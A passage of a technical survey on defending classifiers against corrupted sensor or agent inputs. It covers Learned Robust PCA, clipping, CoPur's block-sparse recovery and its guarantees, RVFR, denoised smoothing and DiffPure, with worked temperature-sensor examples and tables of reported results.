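If a room's temperature is always between 0 and 40 degrees, a first guess of 20 is at most 20 degrees off. Suppose the room is at 0 and the sensors read (0, 0, 0, 900, 900). With the threshold ζ = 20, the accurate sensors each contribute −20 and the false ones +20, so the average is −4 and the guess moves to 16. In the next layer, ζ = 16 and the guess moves to 12.8. If each threshold is 80% of the previous one, the guess is within a tenth of a degree of the true temperature after 24 layers.

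With the same thresholds, this small network handles any one or two corrupt sensors, however large their false values. If two sensors are corrupt and the guess is within ζ of the truth, the three honest sensors remove three fifths of the error, leaving at most 0.4ζ, and the corrupt sensors add at most 0.4ζ. The new error is therefore at most 0.8ζ, which is the next threshold.

The thresholds have to shrink at the right speed. If they halve at each layer, the guess in this example never gets below 12 degrees, because the uncorrupted sensors lose their influence too early. Halving works well on (0, 0, 0, 900, −7), where the two false readings pull the guess in opposite directions. A defender who learned thresholds from random false values might therefore choose halving and fail against an attacker whose false readings agree.

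Cai, Liu and Yin (2021), in *Learned Robust PCA*, apply unrolling to a much larger problem. They observe a matrix Y = X + S, where X contains the clean data and S contains outliers. For sensor data, each row might hold one sensor's readings and each column one moment. They assume that X has low rank r, meaning that every column is a combination of the same r basic columns, and they represent it as a product LRᵀ of two thin matrices. The method works as follows:

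1. Remove the obvious outliers from Y using a first threshold, then compute the best rank-r approximation of what remains.
2. Subtract the current estimate LRᵀ from Y. Where the difference is larger than the threshold, assign the excess to S. With a threshold of 10, a difference of 880 puts 870 into S and leaves 10.
3. Adjust L and R to fit Y − S better, using a gradient step with a learned step size.
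4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new threshold and step size.

After step 2, no outlier can influence the fit by more than the threshold, as in the five-sensor network. Ten repetitions use only about twenty learned numbers. Cai and colleagues train the layers one after another to bring LRᵀ close to known clean matrices. Two more numbers set how the thresholds and step sizes change after those layers, so the method can run for as many repetitions as the user wants.

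Their recovery theorem places no limit on the size of the outliers. It states that thresholds exist for which the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and by more than half at the largest allowed step size. These thresholds start at the largest entry of X and then follow the largest remaining error, so the method never marks a clean entry as an outlier. They depend on the unknown X, so the theorem doesn't prove that training will find them.

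The theorem also assumes that the information in X is spread across its rows and columns, and that outliers make up a very small fraction of each row and column. The limit on this fraction is

1/(10,000 μ r^(3/2) κ),

where μ measures how concentrated the information is and κ is the ratio between the strongest and weakest components of X. Both are at least 1, so even in the best case only one entry in 10,000 can be corrupt. A sensor that sends false readings all the time corrupts its entire row, which the theorem doesn't allow.

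In experiments the method tolerated far more outliers than the theorem allows. It recovered all ten test matrices with half the entries corrupt and eight of ten with 60% corrupt, but none at 65%. ScaledGD, the hand-tuned algorithm it builds on, recovered none at 50%. However, the outliers in these experiments were at random positions and no larger than a typical clean entry, whereas the theorem covers a few outliers of any size. Neither the experiments nor the theorem covers a few compromised agents that send large values all the time.

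Learned Robust PCA is also fast. It separated moving objects from background in a 965-frame parking-lot video in 16 seconds, compared with 260 for ScaledGD. On ultrasound images it took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 920 for a learned method designed for that task, but had about twice the error. Settings learned on 1,000 × 1,000 matrices also worked on 3,000 × 3,000 ones after Cai and colleagues rescaled the thresholds. They took seven steps, compared with six for settings learned at the larger size.

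### Clipping to the clean range

A much simpler way to deal with huge values is to clip them. The defender records the range of each feature in clean data and moves any value outside that range to the nearest end. If a room is always between 0 and 40 degrees, a reading of 9 million becomes 40 and a reading of −7 becomes 0. Clipping leaves clean values in the range unchanged and never moves a false value further from the truth.

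Clipping readings to the range 0 to 40 degrees limits an otherwise unbounded attack, but the attacker can still move a true reading of 20 by 20 degrees. A typical image bound of ε = 8/255 would allow a change of only about 1.25 degrees on this scale. The clipped attack can therefore be about 16 times as large, or 32 times for a true reading of 0. A purifier trained only on changes within ε would still receive corruptions much larger than any in its training data.

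Clipping can still help a great deal. When Markou turned it off for one set of photographs, the denoiser's mean squared error rose by about 7% at σ = 15 and 67% at σ = 50. But raw images already have a fixed pixel range, and Zhong and Liu's patch attacks succeeded within it.

The defender can also reject an out-of-range value and treat it as missing. This is often better than clipping, because a missing block does less damage than a false one. With readings of (20, 20, 900, 900, 900), clipping gives (20, 20, 40, 40, 40), whose median is 40. Rejection leaves the two readings of 20, whose median is correct even though the attacker controls three of the five sensors. The purifier needs training with missing blocks for this to work.

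Clipping and rejection can both fail when genuine readings leave their usual range. If the upper limit is 40 degrees and a fire heats the room to 60, clipping returns 40 and rejection discards every reading. A wider range reduces this risk but lets the attacker make larger changes. For features computed by another network, the defender has to estimate the range from clean examples, and a small sample may miss rare but legitimate values.

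### Why a moderate corruption can do more harm

Once a defence removes extreme values, an attacker does better with plausible ones. Suppose a purifier for slightly noisy sensors finds the median reading and averages all readings within 5 degrees of it. Three uncompromised sensors read 20 degrees, and the attacker sets the other two to the same value as each other.

| False readings | Purifier's output |
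|---|---|
| 22 | 20.8 |
| 25 | 22 |
| 26 | 20 |
| 900 | 20 |

The error is largest at 25, just inside the cutoff, and disappears at 26. Learned Robust PCA has a milder form of this weakness. An outlier above the threshold keeps some influence, but one below it stays in the data completely.

The difference is greater when the attacker controls three sensors. The range check rejects the 900s in (20, 20, 900, 900, 900), leaving a median of 20, but it accepts all of (20, 20, 35, 35, 35), which has a median of 35. Sending 900 turns three false blocks into three missing ones, so the attacker no longer controls a majority of the readings that remain.

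Real blocks contain many features, so an attacker has more ways to make a corrupted block look plausible. The attacker can keep every feature within its normal range but combine them in a way that never occurs in clean data. An attacker can also copy a whole block from another clean example, such as accelerometer features recorded while the user was running, and send it while the user is sitting. No check on that block alone can detect the substitution, so the purifier has to compare it with the other blocks.

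Training on a wide range of corruption sizes can miss attacks whose false values stay within the clean range. If a defender draws false temperatures uniformly between 0 and 9 million, only about one in 225,000 will be below 40. Clipping or rejecting extreme values first lets the defender concentrate training on false values within the clean range, including blocks copied from other examples.

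## Recovering the clean features by solving a problem for each input

Per-input recovery is an alternative to training a purifier. The defender learns only what clean data look like, then searches for the clean vector that best explains each received vector. This needs no training attacks, so the defender doesn't have to cover every corruption pattern or size of false value in advance. But if the search uses the wrong measure of how well a clean vector explains the received one, a single large false value can still ruin the answer.

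### Projecting onto a model of clean data

The simplest approach is manifold projection, which replaces the input with a nearby point on a learned model of clean data. The best-known example is *MagNet* (2017), in which Meng and Chen trained autoencoders on clean images only. A detector compares each image with its autoencoder reconstruction and rejects the image if the two are far apart. A reformer replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction, to remove changes too small for the detector. On handwritten digits, the defence rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the images from one strong attack at every strength setting they tried, but the attacker didn't know about the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet with knowledge of its design, they needed changes only 37% larger than for an undefended classifier on digits, and 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

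Neither part of MagNet suits a system with a compromised sensor. The detector rejects the whole input, so one bad sensor could stop the system from working. The reformer keeps the system running, but it can let a large error through.

The flat case shows why. Suppose that every clean vector is a combination of the columns of a matrix U. Projection multiplies the received vector by P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ, which leaves clean vectors unchanged, so

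P(l + e) = l + Pe.

The error in the estimate is Pe, so doubling e doubles it. For the five temperature sensors, projection replaces every reading with the mean. If the room is at 20 degrees and one sensor reads 120, the readings are (20, 20, 20, 20, 120) and their mean is 40. An error of 100 in one sensor moves the estimate by 20.

Projection gives this answer because it minimises the sum of squared errors, which is 4 × 20² + 80² = 8,000 for an estimate of 40 and 100² = 10,000 for the correct estimate of 20. Squaring gives one large error so much weight that being wrong about all five sensors produces a smaller total. The sum of absolute errors is 160 for an estimate of 40 but only 100 for an estimate of 20. The median minimises this sum, and here it is exactly right.

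An autoencoder is usually non-linear and doesn't search for the nearest clean point, so it doesn't follow the projection formula exactly. But training it only on clean data doesn't reward it for ignoring a corrupt block.

### How CoPur works

CoPur applies the idea behind the median to blocks of features and a curved model of clean data. Liu and colleagues first train an autoencoder A to reproduce clean feature vectors, then train the classifier on its outputs, because the classifier will receive such outputs in use.

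When a vector h arrives, CoPur looks for a candidate x that the autoencoder would leave unchanged and that agrees with h on as many blocks as possible:

minimise the number of blocks where xᵢ ≠ hᵢ, subject to A(x) = x.

Here xᵢ and hᵢ are the blocks belonging to agent i. The count includes only blocks that arrived. If an agent sends nothing, the condition A(x) = x fills in its block from the others.

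Counting mismatched blocks is the right objective in principle, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. CoPur therefore replaces the count with a sum of lengths:

minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − xᵢ‖, subject to A(x) = x.

The bars denote ordinary Euclidean length, and the sum is called the ℓ2,1 norm. If one block is off by (3, 4), another by (5, 12) and the rest by nothing, the sum is 5 + 13 = 18. The lengths aren't squared, so a very wrong block doesn't dominate the way it does in projection. When each block is a single number, the norm is the sum of absolute errors from the temperature example.

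A real autoencoder never reproduces clean data perfectly, so the version that CoPur actually uses allows a total reconstruction error of up to δ:

minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − xᵢ‖, subject to Σᵢ ‖A(x)ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ δ.

The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* describes a solver with two stages:

1. Search only among the autoencoder's outputs, using gradient descent to find an x′ that makes Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − A(x′)ᵢ‖ small. Stop after 100 steps, or sooner if the gradient is almost zero.
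2. Starting from A(x′), minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − xᵢ‖ + τ Σᵢ ‖A(x)ᵢ − xᵢ‖, where τ = 1,000 heavily penalises candidates that the autoencoder would change. Ten steps were enough, because the first stage had already come close.

The classifier then receives A(x) for the final x. Without an attack, and if the clean vector is within the tolerance δ, the best x is the received vector, since it makes the first sum zero.

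### When the answer is certain to be right

Liu and colleagues prove that this method can recover the clean features exactly, whatever the size of the false values. Take any two different vectors that the autoencoder can output, and let v be the difference between them. The theorem requires that, for every choice of q blocks, v is larger in total on the other blocks than on those q:

Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over the other blocks > Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over the q blocks.

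If this holds, the autoencoder reproduces l exactly, and at most q blocks are corrupt, then l is the only solution.

To prove this, let T be a set of q blocks that includes all the corrupt ones, and let v = l − x be the difference between l and any other candidate x.

- On the blocks outside T, h equals l. The candidate l has no error there, and x has an error of ‖vᵢ‖ in each block.
- On the blocks in T, h equals l + e. The candidate l has an error of ‖eᵢ‖, and x has an error of ‖eᵢ + vᵢ‖, which is at least ‖eᵢ‖ − ‖vᵢ‖.

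Switching from l to x therefore increases the total by Σ ‖vᵢ‖ outside T and reduces it by at most Σ ‖vᵢ‖ inside T. The condition makes the first sum larger, so x always has a larger total than l. The size of e cancels out, so the attacker gains nothing by sending larger values.

This condition is stricter than the basic requirement that clean vectors differ in more than 2q blocks. Suppose the first of the five sensors reports in tenths of a degree, so that clean vectors have the form (10t, t, t, t, t). Any two clean vectors still differ in all five blocks, and a method that counts mismatches would still tolerate two corrupt sensors. But if the room is at 20 degrees and the first sensor sends 350 instead of 200, the sum of errors is 150 for the true temperature and 4 × 15 = 60 for 35 degrees. The relaxed method therefore chooses 35, so an attacker who controls only the first sensor can control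 the answer. Dividing the first reading by 10 fixes this. A defender who uses a method like CoPur should put the blocks on a similar scale before solving.

With an imperfect autoencoder, the guarantee is approximate. Liu and colleagues show that if the difference between the two sums exceeds 2δ whenever v is longer than some Δ, the recovered features are within Δ of the autoencoder's output for the clean features. For five sensors on the same scale, two of them corrupt, a change of s degrees gives a difference of 3s − 2s = s, so the temperature can be off by at most 2δ. With one corrupt sensor, the difference is 4s − s = 3s, and the limit falls to 2δ/3. If δ is half a degree, these limits are one degree and a third of a degree.

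This becomes a guarantee about labels only if the classifier gives the same label everywhere within Δ of the recovered point. Liu and colleagues suggest randomised smoothing for this, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. In their experiments it usually changed accuracy by less than 1%, and they left it out of their reported results. Those results therefore measure accuracy under particular attacks and don't include a certificate for each prediction.

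### The leverage constant

Checking the theorem's condition directly would mean comparing every pair of possible outputs. Liu and colleagues adapt a simpler quantity from robust statistics, called the leverage constant. If the autoencoder's last layer is linear with weight matrix W, every difference v has the form Wz for some vector z. The constant c_q is the smallest share of such a difference that can remain after removing any q blocks:

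c_q = the minimum of Σ ‖(Wz)ᵢ‖ over the remaining blocks ÷ Σ ‖(Wz)ᵢ‖ over all blocks.

The minimum is over every choice of q blocks and every nonzero z. If c_q is above 0.5, the remaining blocks always hold more than half of the difference, so the theorem's condition holds.

For the five temperature sensors, W is a single column of ones, and every difference is spread equally over the sensors.

| Corrupt sensors | Leverage constant | Recovery guaranteed |
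|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | no |

When one sensor reports in tenths of a degree, c₁ is 4/14, or about 0.29, so there is no guarantee even against one attacker.

Real networks are much harder to check. Liu and colleagues could calculate the constant only for extreme cases such as identical agents, and did not compute it for either of the autoencoders they trained. They point to an existing but very slow algorithm for the version without blocks, and leave extending it to the block version for future work.

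Liu and colleagues' autoencoders may have codes too large to guarantee recovery. Suppose for simplicity that the decoder is linear, with a code of r numbers and an output of M blocks of b numbers each. Requiring the difference v between two outputs to be zero on M − 2q blocks imposes (M − 2q)b equations on r unknowns. If r is larger than (M − 2q)b, some non-zero v satisfies them all. Two possible outputs then differ in at most 2q blocks, and some attacks on q agents make them impossible to tell apart. Both autoencoders had a code of 150 numbers. With four agents and 60 features per agent, guaranteed recovery from any one attacker would need a code of at most 120. With ten agents and 32 features per agent, guaranteed recovery from any three attackers would need a code of at most 128.

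This shows that a defender who wants the guarantee should consider the number of attackers when choosing the code size. A narrower code rules out more false explanations but may reproduce clean features less accurately. The guarantee may still hold for the real decoders, because they were non-linear and may not have used all 150 dimensions.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested CoPur on two datasets. ExtraSensory contains the phone-and-watch readings, divided among ten agents. The task was to decide whether a person was sitting, using 1,721 samples from one person for training and 465 for testing. NUS-WIDE contains images with associated text, in five classes: buildings, grass, animal, water and person. Two agents held image features and two held text features. The team trained on 60,000 samples and tested on 1,000 for targeted attacks and 10,000 for untargeted ones.

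The targeted attack is meant to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label. It follows the classifier's gradient for 30 steps on ExtraSensory or 50 on NUS-WIDE, and can change only the corrupt agents' features, but by any amount. The target is always the opposite of the true label on ExtraSensory and "grass" on NUS-WIDE.

The untargeted attack, called feature flipping, is a new one that Liu and colleagues designed. A corrupt agent reverses the sign of its features and multiplies them by a factor a:

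hᵢ = −a lᵢ, so eᵢ = −(1 + a) lᵢ.

The agent needs no information about the classifier, the label or the other agents. The attack works well against projection because e points directly opposite to part of the clean vector, so projection tends to keep much of e. If one of the five temperature sensors flips a reading of 20 with a = 10, it sends −200, which changes the mean to −24 but leaves the median at 20.

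The table shows robust accuracy when only the last agent is corrupt, with a = 10 for feature flipping. The ± figures are the spreads Liu and colleagues report.

| Defence | NUS-WIDE, targeted | ExtraSensory, targeted | NUS-WIDE, flipping | ExtraSensory, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 ± 0.3% | 40.4 ± 16.9% | 68.4 ± 17.5% | 69.6 ± 8.8% |
| Manifold projection | 81.3 ± 1.2% | 53.6 ± 35.7% | 64.3 ± 11.1% | 75.0 ± 4.4% |
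| Randomised smoothing | 41.8 ± 6.3% | 42.4 ± 17.9% | 68.8 ± 16.9% | 70.4 ± 8.0% |
| Randomised ablation | 65.3 ± 5.3% | 59.6 ± 27.5% | 77.2 ± 2.1% | 69.7 ± 12.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 ± 1.9% | 19.8 ± 34.1% | 80.8 ± 2.5% | 78.9 ± 6.8% |
| Adversarial training, one block at a time | 7.3 ± 1.2% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 80.8 ± 2.5% | 71.1 ± 5.7% |
| CoPur | 83.7 ± 0.9% | 79.0 ± 5.0% | 82.1 ± 0.7% | 82.6 ± 2.7% |

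Randomised ablation takes a vote over random subsets of the agents. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of randomised smoothing that added noise only to the block known to be corrupt. This helped little, and the method reached 48.7% on NUS-WIDE and 42.0% on ExtraSensory under the targeted attack.

The comparison with projection is the most informative because both methods used the same autoencoder and classifier, so any difference comes from the optimisation step. Under the targeted attack on NUS-WIDE, that step added only 2.4 percentage points. When a second agent sent nothing during the attack, CoPur scored 71.8% and projection 70.7%, a gap smaller than either method's spread. On this dataset, most of the protection from targeted attacks came from the autoencoder and the classifier trained on its outputs.

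On ExtraSensory, CoPur led projection by 25.4 points under the targeted attack, but the exact size of the lead is uncertain. Projection's score had a spread of 35.7 points, and the test set had only 465 samples from one person. When two more agents stopped sending features, which should have made the task harder, projection's accuracy rose to 75.2%, compared with 81.1% for CoPur. CoPur's results were much more consistent, which matters to a defender who will deploy only one trained system.

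The gap between CoPur and projection was clearer under feature flipping on NUS-WIDE, where projection did slightly worse than no defence. CoPur's lead over randomised ablation was smaller, at 82.1% to 77.2%. That lead nearly disappeared, at 74.1% to 73.6%, when another agent sent nothing during the attack.

Adversarial training almost completely failed under targeted attacks, even though its training attacks used the same target labels. Under feature flipping, it came within 1.3 points of CoPur on NUS-WIDE and 3.7 on ExtraSensory, so a defender who tested only that attack could easily mistake it for a good alternative.

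CoPur also withstood three flipping agents out of ten on ExtraSensory. Its accuracy was clearly lower with four, but still better than that of the other methods. Without an attack, its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 83.5% for the unprotected system, so the defence did not reduce clean accuracy on this dataset.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The targeted attack seems to have been weaker against CoPur than against some of its rivals. Liu and colleagues define the attack as minimising the loss of the classifier f on the received features, with no recovery step in between. This makes it adaptive against an adversarially trained classifier, where f is the entire defended system, but oblivious against CoPur and projection. The gap between 79.0% and 0.0% on ExtraSensory may therefore come partly from the attack. Feature flipping doesn't make up for the missing adaptive test, because it also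 ignores the defence and its amplified values are unlike anything in clean data.

An attacker who knew about the recovery step could look for another vector on the autoencoder's manifold that has the wrong label but closely matches the honest agents' blocks. The corrupt agents would then send their blocks of that vector. This attack fails like any other if the theorem's condition holds, but otherwise the optimisation may return the false vector instead of the true one.

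The solver is another weak point. The theorem describes the best possible solution, but the autoencoder makes the problem non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a worse one. The theorem does not guarantee that 100 steps followed by ten more will find the best solution.

The method is also slow, taking a few seconds to purify one sample on a graphics processor. At three seconds each, the 10,000 NUS-WIDE test samples would take more than eight hours, while training the whole system took about two hours. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for recommending music, but not for approving card payments. Unrolled networks avoid most of this delay, though nobody seems to have unrolled CoPur's own optimisation.

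### Later tests with more attackers and subtler ones

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) tested CoPur in a system that should suit it well. Each of 17 clients has its own complete classifier and sends its scores for every class to a server, which combines them into one answer. Because the clients all do the same job, their blocks overlap far more than those of a microphone and an accelerometer.

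CoPur's accuracy on CIFAR-10 nevertheless fell almost to chance when one flipping client raised its amplification from 1 to 16, or when the number of flipping clients rose from one to four. It held up better on CIFAR-100. Projection did worse than CoPur overall.

The sensitivity to amplification is surprising because the size of the corruption cancels out in the theorem. Either the trained autoencoder didn't meet the theorem's condition or the solver missed the best solution. The second explanation is plausible because the gradient of a length doesn't grow with distance. If the search starts from the received vector, a limited number of steps may not bring it back from a very distant false value. Dhasade and colleagues allowed between 10 and 40 steps in the final optimisation, compared with 10 in the original experiments.

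Dhasade and colleagues' own defence is a trained network that works in a single pass. It puts every client's scores through the same small network, takes a trimmed mean of the results (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values), and uses a second small network to choose the label. Each training step used 300 random sets of attackers, drawn from the 3,213 possible sets of up to four clients. The order of the clients does not affect the output, so what the network learns from one set of attackers carries over to others.

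This network was much more stable than CoPur under attack. With four attackers, its lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 across six attacks was 48.2%, compared with 27.8% for the best of several fixed rules such as the median. One attack followed the gradient through the whole defence. Under that attack, the network kept 83.0% accuracy on a set of news articles even when the attacker took at least twice as many steps as in training. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower than CoPur's, at 70.5% compared with 73.0%.

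This is some of the best evidence against Liu and colleagues' doubt about learned defences, but it isn't conclusive. The network outputs a label without reconstructing the clean features. It also receives probabilities, which an attacker can't push above 1, whereas CoPur received raw scores with no upper limit. Dhasade and colleagues attribute much of CoPur's trouble to this difference. Converting the scores to probabilities before running CoPur would have made the comparison fairer.

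Subtler corruption can also defeat CoPur. In *RIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) tested it against LR-BA, an attack in which a corrupt participant trains a small model to guess the label from its own features. The attacker averages the features that this model confidently assigns to the target class, then adjusts the average to make the model even more confident. The result looks like an ordinary block from the wrong class. CoPur was vulnerable in most of their scenarios, which had one attacker among four participants or several among eight.

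Cho and colleagues say that malicious features close to the manifold can survive the recovery step, but the theorem makes no exception for plausible values, just as the median of (20, 20, 20, 35, 35) is 20 however plausible 35 is. LR-BA can succeed only if the condition fails, the solver misses the solution, or the autoencoder is inaccurate enough to allow a harmful error. Its success therefore suggests that the guarantee didn't apply to the systems Cho and colleagues trained. Their own defence predicts each participant's block from the others and replaces blocks that don't match.

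### Attacks that begin during training

CoPur assumes that the defender has clean data for training the autoencoder, but its predecessor, RVFR, does not. Liu and colleagues designed RVFR for federated systems in which a participant may plant a backdoor.

RVFR first trains each participant's feature extractor separately with the server, so that a malicious participant can't interfere with the others. It then trains an autoencoder while setting aside a small number of training examples that don't fit. Next, it repairs every training example with an optimisation like the first stage of CoPur's solver, and trains the final classifier on the repaired features. It repairs new inputs the same way.

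For the flat case, Liu and colleagues prove that the autoencoder finds the correct subspace if the share β of poisoned examples satisfies

β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121 μ r),

where r is the dimension of the subspace and μ measures how much any direction depends on just a few examples. With r = 10 and the best case of μ = 1, at most about 0.7% of the examples can be poisoned. They have no such proof for a curved manifold.

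On NUS-WIDE with one malicious participant out of four, RVFR cut the backdoor's success rate from 49.3% to 3.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. With two participants, one of them malicious, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 9.5%. The recovery theorem doesn't apply to the second result, since it requires an honest majority. The attacker in these tests had not adapted to the defence, and the trigger may have failed because the repaired training data no longer linked it to the target label.

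### Other models of clean data and corruption

The same approach works with other models of clean data. Yi, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Outlier Detection using Generative Models with Theoretical Performance Guarantees*, use a generator G, a network that turns a short code z into a realistic signal. They receive y = MG(z) + e, where M is a known measurement matrix and e contains a few errors of any size. They then search for the code that minimises the sum of absolute errors,

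‖MG(z) − y‖₁.

Every candidate is an output of the generator, so the search needs no separate condition like A(x) = x. If M leaves the signal unchanged and the errors come in blocks, the method is close to the first stage of CoPur.

Yi and colleagues found that plain gradient descent on this sum gave poor reconstructions, but squaring the whole sum worked in practice. Unlike squaring each error, this keeps the best answer the same, because the smallest sum also has the smallest square. They also developed a method that alternates between updating the code, using a linear approximation of the generator, and updating its estimate of the errors, setting small ones to zero. In their experiments, the approach beat the usual least-squares method. They also proved that recovery is possible for generators with random weights, but the proof is for minimising the number of errors, which is too hard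 to do directly.

*Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022) represents an attacked image as a combination of clean training images plus a combination of example perturbations. Its blocks correspond to classes and types of attack, whereas CoPur's correspond to agents. The method looks for a solution that uses as few classes and attack types as possible, which gives a repaired image, a label and a guess at the kind of attack.

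On photographs of 38 people's faces, an ordinary network averaged 24.3% accuracy under three kinds of small attack. Repairing the images first raised this to 91%, and taking the label directly from the solution gave 96.3%. The method identified the type of attack only 55.7% of the time. On handwritten digits, the method averaged 82.8%, compared with 73.6% for the best adversarially trained network. These results don't apply to stickers or compromised sensors, because the attacks were small and the method relies on a stock of similar examples. A defender would need different building blocks for the corruption, such as one for each agent.

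In *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) replace the stock of clean images with a generator. They prove that, under certain conditions, their algorithm converges linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. CoPur has no comparable result for its solver. A similar proof for blocks controlled by agents would close one of the main gaps between CoPur's recovery theorem and the answers its solver computes.

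## Purifiers trained on random noise, including diffusion models

A defender can train a purifier without generating any attacks, by adding Gaussian noise to clean inputs and teaching the network to remove it. This avoids having to guess what an attacker will do, but a purifier that Naseer and colleagues trained this way was ineffective against some attacks, presumably because an attack doesn't look like Gaussian noise. The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every incoming input before denoising it. The network then receives roughly the kind of input it trained on, and enough noise should mask the attacker's perturbation.

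### Denoised smoothing and its certificate

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, used added noise to obtain a certificate, a proof that no attack up to a certain size can change a prediction. Their method builds on randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Liu and colleagues suggested adding to CoPur. For an input x, the system outputs whichever label

f(D(x + δ))

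gives most often, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every value, D is the denoiser and f is the classifier. Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly, so without D the vote would often be close or wrong.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. They trained one version to minimise pixel error and another to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The second version did better on CIFAR-10, which fits Liao and colleagues' experience with pixel losses. For classifiers they couldn't look inside, they trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers. This produced robustness certificates for commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

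Suppose the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the vote splits 90% to 10%, then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

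The proof depends on how much the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. Moving the input by a distance ‖e‖ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖e‖/σ. A perturbation of length 0.25 is one standard deviation, so at worst it cuts the winning label's share from 90% to 61%, and the label doesn't change. At length 0.32 the guaranteed share falls to 50%. The result holds for any denoiser and any classifier, even if the attacker knows everything about both, so an attack like the one that broke HGD can't break it. However, the system has to estimate the shares from many noisy copies of each input, with a small chance that the estimate is wrong.

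On ImageNet, adding a denoiser to a standard classifier raised the share of images it labelled correctly with a certified radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. A classifier trained on noisy images from the start reached 52%. At a radius of 1.5, denoised smoothing certified only 6%.

Salman and colleagues stress that their denoisers are "not intended to remove the adversarial noise". The denoisers only have to remove the noise the defender added, so a better denoiser gives larger certificates. Researchers have since replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), this method runs the model only at the time step whose noise level matches σ. Denoising over many steps would be slower and would accumulate errors.

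### Why the certificate doesn't cover a patch

Suppose a sticker covers 32 × 32 pixels of a photograph and changes each of the 3,072 colour values there by half the pixel range. This change has length 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7, while the certificate in the example above covers changes only up to length 0.32. With σ = 0.25, the sticker moves the input by about 111 standard deviations of the noise. Even turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the largest radius in Salman and colleagues' main results.

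A more decisive vote would help only a little. If 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the defender could be 99.9% confident that p_A was at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem either, because covering the sticker with a 90% vote would take a σ of about 21.6. That is more than twenty times the full pixel range, and no classifier could reach a 90% vote on images that noisy.

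The missing certificate doesn't prove that the sticker would work. The formula depends only on the length of e, so it doesn't use the 98% of pixels that the sticker leaves untouched. Defences that do certify against patches, such as PatchCleanser, rely on those untouched pixels.

The certificate is also small for dense attacks on large images. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52.

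### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise ranging from barely visible to overwhelming. It can generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses an existing diffusion model to purify inputs to an existing classifier, without retraining either.

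1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise). For the main CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues chose 0.1.
2. Shrink the received image h slightly and add noise, giving √α · h + √(1 − α) · n. Here n is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Remove the noise in about a hundred small steps. Each step moves the image towards more probable images and adds a little fresh noise.
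4. Pass the result to the classifier.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives a standard noise schedule in which t* = 0.1 corresponds to 100 steps out of 1,000 and α is about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 scale. This is more than five times the largest change an attack of 8/255 can make.

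Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. As *NADD* points out, this doesn't guarantee that a purified image keeps its original class. Nie and colleagues also limit the distance between the purified image and the clean one. With high probability,

‖P(h) − l‖ ≤ ‖e‖ + (two terms that grow with t*).

The right-hand side of the bound includes the full length of the perturbation at every noise level, so the theorem does not rule out that DiffPure removes none of it. The other terms are also large. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, one is about 27, while a dense attack of 8/255 has a length of about 3.5 on the same scale. Evidence that DiffPure works therefore has to come from experiments.

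### Choosing the noise level

Adding too little noise leaves the attack effective, while adding too much removes details the classifier needs. In one of Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, raising the noise level t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. The best level also depended on the attack, and was highest, at 0.15, for StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy rose until t* reached about 0.2, then fell.

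Purification can reduce accuracy on clean images much more when there are more classes. Dou and colleagues report that DiffPure's clean accuracy was 92.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 45.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Two other diffusion purifiers kept about 66% on CIFAR-100, so the loss isn't entirely due to the dataset.

### Why a large patch survives the noise

DiffPure's noise affects a small dense attack and a patch very differently. The table compares them on a CIFAR-10 image, with noise of standard deviation 43. The dense attack moves every pixel value up or down by 8 in an irregular pattern, and the patch brightens a 5 × 5 square by 128.

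| Strength relative to the noise | Dense attack | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| At a single value | 0.19 | 3.0 |
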